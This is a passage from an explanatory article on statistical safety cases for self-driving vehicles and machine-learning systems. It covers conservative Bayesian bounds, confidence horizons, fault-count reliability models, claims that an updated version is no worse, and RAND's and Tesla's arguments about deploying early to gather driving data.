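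The restricted-site fleet's past operation eventually supports confidence in all of its remaining operation. Production stops after 16 years, and each vehicle retires at 25. On those figures, the fleet completes a sixth of its lifetime operation after about 13 years. From then on, a horizon of five times its past operation covers all that remains.

### A small failure rate instead of none

A self-driving car on public roads depends on machine learning throughout, and nobody expects it to be free of dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues replace the claim that the failure rate is zero with a claim that it is below some small bound, and treat that bound as if it were zero for a short period.

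They imagine a decision-maker who is 80% confident that a new car causes no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. That is near the average for human drivers, so the car is not yet good enough to sell. The decision-maker requires 90% confidence in an accident-free test, and the table gives *k* = 3. One car runs for a month. Three cars can then run for the next month, which brings the total to four car-months and would allow up to twelve more. The tester uses nine cars in the third month. After 13 accident-free car-months, the horizon is 39, enough to keep all nine cars on the road for another 4.3 months. (Bishop and colleagues describe the second month as having a "probability of mishap at most 90%", evidently a slip for 10%.)

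This approximation works only for small amounts of driving. Each car covers 10,000 kilometres a month, so 100 car-months make a million kilometres. Over that distance, a car exactly at the bound has a 1% chance of an accident, which is small enough to ignore compared with the permitted 10%. The nine cars would bring the total to 52 car-months by the end of their horizon. The next full stage would bring it to 208, and the approximation would no longer hold.

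Bishop and colleagues can drop the approximation and calculate the worst case exactly, but then they face a ceiling. Suppose the decision-maker knows only that the pfd is probably below a bound *b*. The worst case puts the good system exactly at *b*, and no record of mishap-free use can move it any lower. The probability of getting through *m* future demands therefore never exceeds

(1 − *b*)^*m*

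With a bound of 1 in 1,000, an operator whose system had completed a billion demands without a mishap could claim at most 37% confidence that the next thousand would also be free of mishaps. Bishop and colleagues say nobody would believe such a forecast. The figure is so low because the decision-maker gave no opinion about how the probability below the bound was distributed, and the method always assumes the worst possibility.

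For any required confidence, the ceiling limits the horizon, however long the record. At 95%, *m* cannot be more than about 0.05/*b*. If the bound is one accident in 100 million kilometres, the limit is about 5 million kilometres, which a thousand cars each driving 10,000 kilometres a month would cover in two weeks.

To go further, the developer needs a lower bound or a more detailed prior, supported by evidence other than the clean record. Bishop and colleagues suggest larger simulations and mathematical proofs of some safety properties. They admit that further study is needed to determine how far such work would extend the horizon for cars on public roads.

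### What has to stay the same

All these calculations assume that the pfd stays constant. That is plausible for a vehicle in a mine, where engineers traditionally avoid changing safety-critical functions because a change undermines costly verification. For cars on public roads, the calculations apply only between updates, unless the developer can show that the new version is no worse than the old.

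Future use must also resemble past use. A single test car cannot sample every region where the fleet will eventually drive, just as the summer log could not cover the shuttle on ice. The argument is supposed to help most in the first small stages, but it is weaker there because a handful of vehicles will meet only a narrow range of conditions. Expansion also tends to bring new places and customers. A horizon of five times past operation covers only five times as much of the same operation, which may not be what the operator has planned.

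The assumption that demands are independent is not strictly true, because neighbouring miles have the same weather and traffic, and conditions that cause one failure may cause several. Bishop and colleagues think independence is a tolerable approximation if mishaps are rare enough.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if an assessor doubts that tests are independent. In their model, one failure can make the next more or less likely. At one extreme, the outcome of the first demand determines the outcome of every later one. A system with a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 1 in 10,000 then has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, however long the record is. If the assessor gives any prior probability to positive correlation, her worst-case confidence in a bound on the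 pfd rises for a while as clean tests accumulate, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero.

The fall makes sense because even a very reliable system should fail eventually, so a long enough run without failures starts to look suspicious. The tests may have been too easy, or the equipment that records failures may not be working. For example, the shuttle's trips may all have taken place when the track was empty, or the collision sensor may have been disconnected.

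*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the analysis to systems that may have no faults. Confidence in the bound then keeps rising, but only up to a ceiling. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the system is fault-free and 5% that the tests are positively correlated can never get above about 94.7%. If the assessor rules out a fault-free system, a small doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly weaken the bound. In one case, 100,000 clean tests support a pfd of about 1 in 21,000 at 99% confidence if the tests are independent. With a prior probability of only 0.35% that they are positively correlated, the same tests support a pfd of 1 in 10.

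An isolated failure can help here. If one test fails and the next succeeds, the first result cannot have determined all the others, so a long run of successes afterwards becomes persuasive again. This holds only if the assessor's prior confidence in the system was stronger than her suspicion that the results are positively correlated. Otherwise, her worst-case confidence in the system stays at zero after an isolated failure, however many successes follow.

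These results do not carry over directly to the confidence horizon, because they concern the size of the pfd rather than the chance of a mishap in the next period. In the extreme case, a system that passed its first test would keep passing forever, whatever its pfd. The practical danger for an operator is that conditions change and the run of easy trips ends, but Salako and Zhao's model does not represent changes over time. They also leave open whether forecasts of mishap-free operation are more or less robust than bounds on the pfd.

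### Where the prior comes from

Small errors in *P* can change the horizon substantially. In the restricted-site example, the operator reached month 24 with a *P* of 0.92 and a horizon of about 10.5 months. If the correct *P* was 0.82, *k* falls from 5 to 1 and the horizon falls to 4.4 months. If it was 0.5, the horizon is less than two months. The trip log cannot be used to determine which figure is correct, because a clean record is compatible with all three.

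Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two ways to support *P*. The first uses the record of the development process. If the same organisation has built a series of similar systems in the same way, and none of them turned out to have dangerous faults, the next one probably has none either. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* applies this method, using the operating experience of earlier, similar systems. The second is to estimate how many faults usually remain before the final checks and what share of them the checks catch. If similar programs reach the final checks with an average of two faults, and the checks catch 95% of them, an average of 0.1 faults will remain, so the chance that a program has none is at least 90%.

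Both ways need facts that nobody can know for certain. An old system that has never failed may still have a fault that nothing has triggered yet, and no one can say what share of faults a check catches without knowing how many it missed. Strigini and Povyakalo respond by claiming only that earlier systems had a pfd very close to zero, which leads back to the ceiling. They acknowledge that good evidence about how well development methods work is not widely available, and think the approach may suit organisations that keep thorough records. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to test whether following a standard justifies confidence that software is fault-free, and whether that confidence justifies a forecast of failure-free operation.

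A high *P* is hard to believe for a complex learned system. Bishop and colleagues think it plausible only where a simple, well-verified guard can handle every dangerous situation that can arise at the site. A developer who chooses a value of *P* only because it produces the desired horizon has assumed the conclusion, and checking the mathematics will not reveal this.

### After one mishap

A single mishap caused by the system's design defeats the argument. A system with a pfd of zero cannot fail, so the probability that the pfd is zero drops from *P* to zero. That leaves the faulty case, for which the engineers gave only a total probability. The worst value of *q* is then close to 1, and confidence in any future operation falls to zero, however many trips came before the mishap.

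Strigini and Povyakalo regard this as a merit. When a supposedly fault-free product fails, engineers normally stop citing the old argument, take the product out of service and look for the cause. They may be able to show that the design was not to blame, or that the fault is too rare to matter. Bishop and colleagues add that an early mishap is alarming, because a car that meets a target of one serious accident in 100 million kilometres has only a 0.1% chance of having one in its first 100,000.

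The reaction makes less sense for a large fleet with a long record. Suppose a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10,000 is acceptable and the system exactly meets it. The system has a 10% chance of at least one mishap in its first 1,000 demands, and an even chance by about 7,000. A fleet of millions of cars will have accidents even if it is much safer than human drivers. After many accidents, analysts can estimate the rate with ordinary statistics. In 2022, Bishop and colleagues had no method for cases with only one or two.

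Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, supply part of one. They calculate the worst-case probability of future failure-free operation after any number of observed failures, and Strigini and Povyakalo's result is a special case. The assessor has to say more at the start, dividing the possible pfds into at least three ranges, including a middle one for systems that are very reliable but not perfect. If she used only "good" and "bad" ranges, the worst case after a failure would make the good systems perfect, which the failure rules out, and the bad ones certain to fail. If she also gives a separate probability to a pfd of exactly zero, that does not count as one of the three ranges.

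The paper's numerical example calculates how many demands a system must handle without failure before an assessor can be about 99% confident that it will also handle the next 46 without failure. One column gives the results when every probability of failure on demand (pfd) from 0 to 1 is treated as equally likely. The other gives the worst case when the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three pfd ranges, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000.

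| Failures observed | Total demands needed, all pfds equally likely | Total demands needed, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

A failure no longer defeats the argument, but the tester needs much more evidence to recover from a second failure. If the upper edge of the middle range is above about 1 in 4,600, no amount of failure-free operation after a failure will bring confidence back to 99%. The totals are so large partly because this illustrative prior gives only a 1 in 10,000 chance that the pfd is below 1 in 10,000. A developer of a safety-critical system would usually start with much stronger evidence.

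Stronger evidence does not remove the limit. Salako and Muhammad also consider a system with 90% prior confidence that it has no faults, and most of the remaining 10% on very small pfds. As long as the system doesn't fail, confidence that it will handle the next 10,000 demands without failure can climb towards 100%. After one failure, that confidence can never exceed 90.5% if the middle range ends at 1 in 100,000, and the ceiling is below 0.01% if the range ends at 1 in 1,000. The engineers have to justify the middle range before the system starts operating, although they will need it only if their main claim turns out to be wrong.

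In practice, the operator will want to repair the fault. Salako and Muhammad cite a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and Wright, which found it more conservative to keep both the failure and the earlier successes, and assume that the repair achieved nothing, than to discard the old record and count clean demands again from zero. Even that assumption is too optimistic if the repair made the system worse. Bishop and colleagues warn that repeated repairs to a machine-learning system might move its pfd up and down with no lasting improvement.

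## Counting improvement that can be bounded in advance

A developer who expects to make many repairs may want the safety case to count some of the resulting improvement before the service starts. On one view, it can do so if the developer first works out how bad the system could still be after a stated amount of use and repair, assuming the least favourable facts compatible with what the engineers know. The safety case may then rely on that pessimistic figure, but not on the improvement the developer hopes for. A reviewer can check how the figure was derived and challenge its assumptions, which she can't do with a mere promise to retrain the system later.

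Reliability growth models, which extrapolate a falling failure rate, do not meet the condition. They assume that each fault triggers failures at random times. Engineers fix a fault whenever it causes a failure, record how long the software ran between failures, and use the record to predict the time to the next one. The models differ in their assumptions, such as how much each fault adds to the overall failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) reports that plausible assumptions have been a poor guide to which model will predict well, and that no model has proved accurate everywhere. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield) says that the models tend to work over the short term but not over periods many times longer than the record. Safety cases usually concern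 these longer periods.

### A bound that needs only a count of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield's 1996 alternative starts from *N*, the number of faults in the software at release, and makes no use of the failure record. Each fault causes failures at its own rate of *L* per hour, which nobody needs to know. The rates have to stay constant, so the software must face the same mix of inputs throughout. Engineers have to correct a fault as soon as it causes a failure, and removing one fault must not change the others' rates.

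A fault with rate *L* gets through *T* hours without causing a failure with probability e^(−*LT*). It can cause later failures only if it has got through, so its expected contribution to the failure rate after *T* hours is

*L* e^(−*LT*)

As with the worst *q* for an unchanged system, the worst fault is neither very frequent nor very rare. Setting the derivative with respect to *L* to zero gives *L* = 1/*T*, which after 10,000 hours means one failure every 10,000 hours, and a contribution of 1/(e*T*). No fault can contribute more than this, whatever its rate, so *N* faults contribute at most

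*N*/(e*T*)

With 100 faults and 10,000 hours, the expected failure rate is at most 0.0037 failures an hour, or one every 272 hours. That is a poor rate for anything dangerous, but the engineers could have written this bound into the safety case before release.

Suppose the shuttle has 20 dangerous faults when its service begins. With *T* counted in trips instead of hours, the bound *N*/(e*T*) reaches 1 in 1,000 after about 7,400 trips. The earlier calculation needed only 3,000 trips for that figure, but all of them had to be free of mishaps. Here the shuttle may have as many as 20 mishaps along the way, provided the engineers fix the cause each time. The earlier bound holds at 95% confidence, while *N*/(e*T*) limits the average chance of a mishap over all the ways the trips might have gone.

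The true average equals the bound only if every fault has a rate of exactly 1/*T*, and real faults vary in rate. If the rates of the 100 faults were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over five orders of magnitude, the expected rate after 10,000 hours would be about 0.0009 an hour, roughly a quarter of the bound. Bishop and Bloomfield think the bound is too high by less than a factor of ten for most realistic software.

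Bishop and Bloomfield's *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects* extends the theory to the probability of surviving a further period of use. The same kind of calculation shows that the software with 100 faults, after its 10,000 hours, has at least a 69% chance of running for another 100 hours without a failure, but may have practically no chance of running for another 10,000. After the same 10,000 hours of use, a program with a single fault has at least a 75% chance of running for another 10,000 without a failure. If there is only a 10% chance that the fault exists, that probability rises to at least 97.5%.

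### Estimating the number of faults

Bishop and Bloomfield tested the original bound against several failure records. One came from an experiment on three programs, which they treated as a single system with 31 faults. Most intervals between failures were longer than the bound required. One interval was far shorter, because a correction had introduced a new fault, but reliability soon recovered. In two older industrial data sets, the software sometimes did worse than the bound, perhaps because people had started using it in new ways. Telephone exchange software sometimes did more than ten times better than the bound, and its worse results seemed to follow installation at new sites.

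Bishop and Bloomfield chose *N* with hindsight in these comparisons. For the experiment, they used the number of faults that testers had found, and for the industrial data they added 50% to the number of known faults. The results support the step from *N* to the bound, but they don't show that anyone can estimate *N* at release. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a guidance document that leaves out methods for predicting reliability from measurements of the development process, because they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The effect of an error in *N* is at least simple, since the bound should be twice as high if there are twice as many faults as the engineers thought.

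### Mishaps along the way

The bound isn't useful for the first weeks of a service, because it grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. The total number of mishaps over a system's life is a better measure of what the public is being asked to accept. Bishop's 2013 model, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite in support of repairing systems in service, is about that total.

In the simplest case, engineers investigate each mishap and remove its fault with probability *r*. A fault then causes an average of 1/*r* mishaps before it is gone, or fewer if the system retires first. So *N* faults cause at most

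*N*/*r*

expected mishaps, whatever their rates. If the shuttle has 20 dangerous faults and half of the repairs work, the operator should expect no more than 40 mishaps, however long the service runs.

Because the total doesn't grow with use, the average risk falls as use increases. Forty mishaps in a million trips is 1 in 25,000. If a fleet of aircraft has one dangerous fault, and the repair is sure to work, engineers can expect at most one catastrophic failure in 100 million flight hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is ten times aviation's target, but they could claim it before the first flight if they knew there was only one fault. To meet the target, they would have to expect no more than 0.1 faults at release, which is close to claiming that there are none. The first passengers also face more risk than the lifetime average, because faults with high rates cause their mishaps early.

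Near misses lower the total, because engineers can learn from them without anyone being hurt. Suppose that a fault, each time something triggers it, causes a mishap with probability *a* and otherwise a near miss. Engineers remove the fault after a near miss with probability *s*. Each triggering therefore removes the fault with probability *ar* + (1 − *a*)*s*, and the expected number of mishaps per fault is

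*a* / [*ar* + (1 − *a*)*s*]

If a fault causes a mishap one time in ten when it is triggered, and engineers fix it after half of the mishaps but only a fifth of the near misses, each fault causes 0.43 mishaps on average instead of two. The shuttle's total falls from 40 to about nine. If the engineers ignore near misses, *s* is zero and the total goes back to 40. Bishop and colleagues mention that aviation has required serious incidents to be reported for many decades, and that accident rates have fallen continuously in that time, although much else about flying has improved too.

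Repairs also take time, and a fleet may keep driving while engineers work on one. If a fault causes frequent mishaps, the delay could be costly, so *N*/*r* no longer holds by itself. Testing before release limits the damage, because it tends to find the frequent faults. Say that testers drive *T* hours before release, and that the fleet drives *D* hours between a fault's first mishap and a repair that always works. The expected number of mishaps from a fault with rate *L* is then

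e^(−*LT*) (1 + *LD*)

If *D* is ten times *T*, the worst possible fault causes about 4.1 mishaps instead of one. A large fleet can easily drive ten times the test distance in the weeks it takes to produce an update.

### Whether retraining fits the assumptions

Engineers can usually correct a fault in conventional software without changing the rest of the program. A neural network has no line of code to correct. The shuttle's developer could instead count each kind of situation that the network handles badly as one fault, but the number of faults would then depend on how finely the developer divides the situations. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case of a program with infinitely many infinitely small faults, where testing and correction do not change the failure rate. Driving on public roads may be closer to this case than conventional software is, since much of the danger could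 come from a vast number of situations that are each very rare.

Retraining also adjusts the whole network, so correcting one kind of error can make others more or less frequent. This violates the assumption that removing one fault doesn't change the rates of the others, and Bishop and Bloomfield's paper doesn't account for it.

The theory can better account for repairs that fail. If a fault causes an average of *d* failures before engineers correct it, the bound becomes *Nd*/(e*T*). If retraining removes the cause of a failure only one time in five, the bound in the example with 100 faults rises from 0.0037 to about 0.018 failures an hour.

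New faults are a bigger problem. Bishop and Bloomfield treat a bad correction as a new fault and count its time from when engineers install it. After another *T* hours, this fault also contributes no more than 1/(e*T*), so they conclude that bad corrections matter little in the long term, and they apply the same argument to upgrades. The argument is reasonable for an occasional bad correction, but not for a developer who retrains every month.

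Consider a fleet that runs 10,000 hours a month and has 100 faults at launch. Engineers correct each fault when it appears, but every monthly update adds one new fault. Adding up the separate bounds just before the next update gives these figures, in failures per 10,000 hours:

| Months since launch | Bound for the original faults | Bound for faults added by updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.07 | 1.11 | 4.18 |
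| 60 | 0.61 | 1.72 | 2.33 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.90 | 2.27 |
| 240 | 0.15 | 2.23 | 2.38 |

The total stops falling after about 100 months and then rises slowly. Just after an update, the newest fault has no bound because the updated system has not yet been used.

New faults also raise the expected lifetime total of mishaps. Suppose that every mishap leads to a retraining, which removes the cause with probability *r* and adds an average of *g* new faults. Each mishap then reduces the number of faults by *r* − *g* on average, and the expected total is *N*/(*r* − *g*). With 20 faults, *r* = 0.5 and *g* = 0.3, the expected total is 100 mishaps, compared with 40 if retraining added no faults. If *g* is as large as *r*, the total has no limit. A developer who wants credit for future retraining on this basis therefore needs evidence about both *r* and *g*, and the faults that retraining introduces are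 harder to count than the ones it was meant to fix.

### When a new version is probably better

A developer can avoid counting faults by comparing one version with the next. In a claim of improvement, the developer states a level of confidence that the new version is no less safe than the one it replaces. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) points out that regulators already use informal claims of this kind. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be at least as safe as before.

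Suppose the operator has 95% confidence that the old shuttle's pfd is below 1 in 1,000, and 90% confidence that the retrained shuttle is no worse. If both claims are true, the new shuttle meets the old bound. There is a 5% chance that the claim about the old shuttle is false and a 10% chance that the claim of improvement is false, so the chance that at least one of them is false cannot be more than 15%. With *C* for the confidence in the old bound and *F* for the confidence in the improvement, the operator's confidence that the new version meets the bound is at least

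*C* + *F* − 1

which is 0.85 here. The rule holds whether or not the two doubts are related.

Each further update lowers the guaranteed confidence in the bound. If the operator is 99% confident in every monthly update and learns nothing else, that confidence falls from 95% to 83% after a year and to 35% after five. To maintain it, the operator has to gather new evidence fast enough to offset the loss from each update.

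*C* and *F* must also be the levels of confidence that the operator has after seeing all the evidence. This matters because a good record for the old version can weaken the claim that the new one is no worse, by raising the standard the new one has to meet. Say the engineers begin with 90% confidence in each claim. In the worst case, there is an 80% chance that both versions are good, a 10% chance that both are equally bad, and a 10% chance that the old version is good and the update has spoiled it. A long clean record for the old version rules out the possibility that both are bad. The chance that the update has spoiled the shuttle is then 10 in 90, so confidence that the new version is no worse falls from 90% to about 89%.

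### Testing the new version as well

Littlewood and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to find the worst-case expected pfd of a new system that has passed some tests of its own. The expected pfd is an average over all the values the pfd might have. In one example, the assessor is 99% confident that the old system's pfd is at most 1 in 1,000, and 90% confident that the new system is no worse. By the rule above, there is at least an 89% chance that the new system also meets that bound. In the worst case before any testing, there is an 11% chance that the new system fails on every demand, so its expected pfd is about 0.11.

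A few tests would expose a system that bad. After ten demands without a failure, the worst-case expected pfd is 0.0051, and after 1,000 it is 0.00104. But it never falls below 0.001, the bound for the old system, however many demands the new system handles without failure, even if the assessor is certain that it is no worse than the old one. This is because the assessor has claimed only that the old system's pfd is at most 0.001 and that the new system's is no higher, so in the worst case both are exactly 0.001.

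To get a lower figure, the assessor has to say more about how good the old system might be. If she also has 50% confidence that the old system has no faults, the figure falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 tests and 0.000037 after 10,000. This works because there is then at least a 40% chance (0.5 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.4) that both systems are fault-free. But a 50% chance of having no faults is rarely believable for a complex learned system.

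An assessor who knows the old system well may be able to give a complete probability distribution for its pfd. Littlewood and colleagues prove that using this distribution as the prior for the new system is too optimistic, even if she is sure that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, the old system's expected pfd is about 1 in 1,000 and the new system passes 100,000 tests. Reusing the old distribution would give the new system an expected pfd of about 9 in a million, but the worst case is 26 in a million. Reusing the distribution means assuming that the new system is as likely as the old one to be very bad, and tests quickly rule out a very bad system. But an improvement might have turned a very bad system into a slightly bad one, which can pass many tests. If the assessor is only 90% sure that the new system is no worse, the worst case rises to 114 in a million.

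The results depend heavily on *F*, but Littlewood and colleagues say they know of no case in which anyone has quantified this confidence in practice, and they chose their own examples arbitrarily. For ordinary bug fixes, they suggest 50% as a conservative value, because programmers are more likely to improve a program than to make it worse. Combined with 95% confidence in the old version, that guarantees only 45% confidence in the new one. Adding a safety check to an otherwise unchanged system would justify a much higher *F*, although the check could introduce a design fault. Retraining changes the network throughout, so a developer would probably need a lot of testing to justify a similarly high *F*.

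### How many of the old miles count

Zhao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to driverless cars and count the miles driven by both versions. They return to the developer whose 90% prior confidence cut the required test to 69 million miles without a death. The developer then installs an update and wants to claim, again with 95% confidence, that the new version is at least as safe as the average human driver:

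| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death that it needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | more than 170 million |

Even if the developer is 99% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more than a quarter as many test miles as the old one did. At 80% confidence, it needs more than twice as many, and the developer may wonder whether to ignore the old version and start again. Zhao and colleagues say that throwing away knowledge may be unwise, though it is worth comparing the two results. The old version needed so few miles because the developer had a strong prior belief in its safety. For the new version, the calculation assumes only that it is probably no worse than the old one, which is a weaker claim. If the evidence for the original 90% confidence, such as the verification of a simple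 safety subsystem, applies equally to the new version, the developer would do better to use it directly.

Miles driven by the old version can replace miles driven by the new one only if the developer is very confident in the update. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, 99% confidence and about 93 million miles by the old version would let the new one start with no miles of its own. Below about 96% confidence, no record of the old version is long enough. At 99%, the new version needs its own miles again once the old version has driven about 14 billion miles without a death, because such a record is evidence that the old version is nearly perfect, and the worst case is then that the update has made it worse.

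The same mathematics applies to an unchanged car that moves to a new city, if the developer is confident that the new roads are no more dangerous. Littlewood and colleagues give Ariane 5 as an example of such confidence being misplaced.

### Whether a trend can justify the confidence

If a developer's past updates have mostly made its car better, the next one probably will too. A long enough trend might therefore supply a value for *F*. Deaths and serious crashes are too rare to show such a trend, but companies that test driverless cars in California have to report disengagements, the occasions when control passes to the human driver. Zhao and colleagues fitted eight growth models to the 528 disengagements in the Waymo reports described earlier. Waymo gave only monthly totals, so the researchers placed the disengagements at random points within each month and repeated the exercise to see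 whether the placement affected the results.

Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues then adjusted each model for its past errors, which brought the forecasts closer together. The best estimate at the end of the period was that the car had an even chance of driving about 7,000 to 8,000 miles before its next disengagement.

Disengagements at that rate are more than 10,000 times as frequent as deaths on American roads, the event that matters most. They are also a doubtful measure of danger. Zhao and colleagues point out that a nervous driver may take over for no good reason, and that driver and car may both miss a danger and avoid harm only by luck. As the car improves, the driver may trust it more and pay less attention, so some of the fall in disengagements could come from more dangers going unnoticed. A company that expects to be judged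 by its disengagements also has an incentive to reduce them even if that doesn't make the car safer.

A better measure of danger would still not show that the latest update was an improvement. Zhao and colleagues think a trend could support a safety claim if the developer had sound evidence that every update reduces hazardous failures. They say nobody has yet devised an argument that would show this, and that doing so may be infeasible. It might help if the developer restricted how it trains the network, ran intensive simulations before each release, and kept adding regression tests.

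They also suggest a more modest use for growth models. A developer could use the forecast as prior confidence in the current version and then test that version in the usual way. The developer would first have to remove the unnecessary takeovers from the data and add the dangers that drivers missed. The model's very high-confidence forecasts would also need a record of being right, which researchers have rarely checked. The Waymo data contain too few disengagements to check this. Over 528 disengagements, a model whose 99% forecasts are reliable should be wrong only about five times, which is too few to distinguish it with any certainty from a model that is wrong twice as often. The models were also not designed for learning systems. Zhao and colleagues knew of only one growth model developed specifically for machine-learning software, a modified version of an older model for conventional programs.

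## Deploying early because use supplies the data for improvement

A developer who cannot show that a driverless car is safe enough may still argue that the public would be worse off without it. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people a year in the United States, and they will keep driving while the car's release is delayed. If some of the data needed to make the car safer can come only from using it, delaying its release also delays the improvement.

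Kalra (2017) made this argument to a committee of the US Congress in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. When a person makes a driving mistake, usually only that person learns from it, but a developer can use one car's mistake to improve every car in the fleet. Requiring cars to be near-perfect before they are allowed on the road might therefore prevent them from ever becoming so, because they need to drive to improve. Kalra compared them to teenagers, who become good drivers only by driving and who endanger themselves and others while they learn.

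The cautious form of the argument would allow driverless cars once they are somewhat safer than the average human driver. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Kalra also considered a bolder form, which would allow cars that are "not quite as safe" as people. More people would die at first, but the cars might become safer than human drivers sooner and save more lives overall. Wide use would also show much faster how safe the cars are. A hundred cars would need more than 12 years to drive 275 million miles, but 10,000 cars would need only six weeks.

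### RAND's forecast

The best-known numbers support the cautious form. RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, which Kalra and her colleague David Groves published in November 2017, compares three rules for putting driverless cars on sale. One allows them when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the others wait until they are 75% or 90% safer. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe the model behind the comparison, which estimates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. If the cars do not change how much people travel, and human drivers get no safer, the core of the calculation is

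lives saved in a year = deaths without driverless cars × their share of miles × their reduction in the death rate

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that level, cars that are 10% safer would save 185 lives a year if they drove 5% of the miles, and cars that are 90% safer would save about 26,600 if they drove 80%.

Kalra and Groves expect cars to improve faster when they drive more miles on more kinds of road. But their model does not predict how fast, because the user enters the cars' safety at release and over time. Other inputs include the growth of travel, the spread of the cars and whether owners can upgrade old ones.

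The two researchers ran 500 scenarios. Over 15 years, the 10% rule saved more lives than the stricter rules in nearly all of them, and over 30 years it did so in all of them, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017). RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two examples:

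| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Cars are nearly perfect (about 90% safer) | By 2035 | By 2040 |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

These projections date from 2017 and start from a 2020 consumer launch that never took place. They are still useful for seeing what the argument depends on.

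A rough version of the calculation assumes 37,000 deaths a year without driverless cars, and that the cars' share of miles and their safety rise in straight lines between the dates in the table. Early release then saves about 780,000 lives and late release about 400,000. Both totals are lower than RAND's, but the ratio is almost the same. If the early cars became nearly perfect in 2040 instead of 2035, early release would still save about 760,000 lives. So in this pair of scenarios, faster learning accounts for very little of the difference, and most of it comes from giving people 20 more years to replace their old cars.

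The early cars have to improve eventually, though. If they stayed 10% safer than human drivers, they would save only about 89,000 lives by 2070, less than a quarter as many as waiting would.

That comparison gives waiting an advantage by assuming that developers can build a nearly perfect car by 2040 without wide use. Kalra and Groves find that waiting can roughly match early release only if safety improves rapidly without wide deployment, which they consider implausible. If they are right, the data from use matters much more than the table suggests, because a developer who waits may have no nearly perfect car to release in 2040.

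Their report suggests that a requirement somewhere between "just better" and "nearly perfect" may save the most lives. They do not conclude that any car better than average should go on sale at once. A crash could provoke a backlash strong enough to stop the industry, and Kalra thought this might lead to more deaths than anything else.

### Ten billion miles

Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, wrote on X in January 2026 that a car would need "roughly 10 billion miles of training data" before it could safely drive itself without supervision, because reality has a "super long tail of complexity", meaning a vast number of situations that each occur rarely. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Elon Musk* reports that he was replying to Paul Beisel, a former Apple and Rivian employee who had praised Tesla's lead in data. CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026) notes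 that the discussion was about Nvidia's plans for self-driving cars, so the large number served to show how far behind a rival was. TeslaMagz reports that Musk had said for years that about 6 billion miles would be needed for broad regulatory approval.

Musk promised very little in this statement. He said that the miles were needed but didn't say whether they would be enough. He gave no crash rate that would count as "safe", no level of confidence and no date. He also didn't say which miles count as training data, although most reports compared his target with the distance driven using Tesla's Full Self-Driving system.

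Tesla's fleet passed that distance within months. Carscoops reported 10.03 billion miles, 3.7 billion of them in cities, with about 29 million more added each day, and saw no sign that an unsupervised version was close. Electrek's *Tesla reaches 10 billion FSD miles* (2026) likewise warned that reaching the milestone would not by itself give Tesla a car that needs no human driver.

Ten billion miles is about 36 times the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. But their calculation was for a car driving on its own, and Tesla's customers were supervising their cars. A safety case would need a forecast for the car alone, and the customers' record reflects the car and driver together.

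Musk's figure also weakens the case for releasing an unsupervised car early, because if he is right about the amount of data, Tesla collected it while people were still responsible for the driving.

### Whether the data could come from somewhere safer

Kalra discussed a still safer source of data, which Tesla announced in 2016. In "shadow mode", a person drives while the software decides what it would have done, without acting on it. Engineers then look for differences between the software's decisions and the driver's. With a large fleet, this could produce in weeks or months data that a small test fleet would take decades to gather. Kalra said that it would allow learning "without putting early adopters and the public at undue risk". This is a considerable concession, since Kalra was arguing that cars need real driving experience.

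She also pointed out that nobody had yet shown that shadow mode was a valid test, that it might be expensive, and that a developer with no cars on the road could not use it. Shadow mode also cannot show how a cyclist or another driver would have reacted to the software's decisions, because those decisions have no effect. Full Self-Driving with a supervisor does reveal those reactions until the supervisor takes over, but it makes the supervisor's attention part of the safety case.

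Simulation has a similar gap. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) imagine a developer who drives 10 billion miles in simulation, based on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. A kind of event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there were 1,000 such kinds, about 370 would be missing, and together they would occur once every 270,000 miles. If one in a hundred of those encounters killed someone, the car would cause a death every 27 million miles, more than three times the human rate.

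This supports the claim that some data comes only from use, but it is much weaker support for using the car without a human driver, because a supervised fleet would meet the same rare events. The developer has to show what unsupervised use would add and how much sooner it would make the car safe.

### A break-even case

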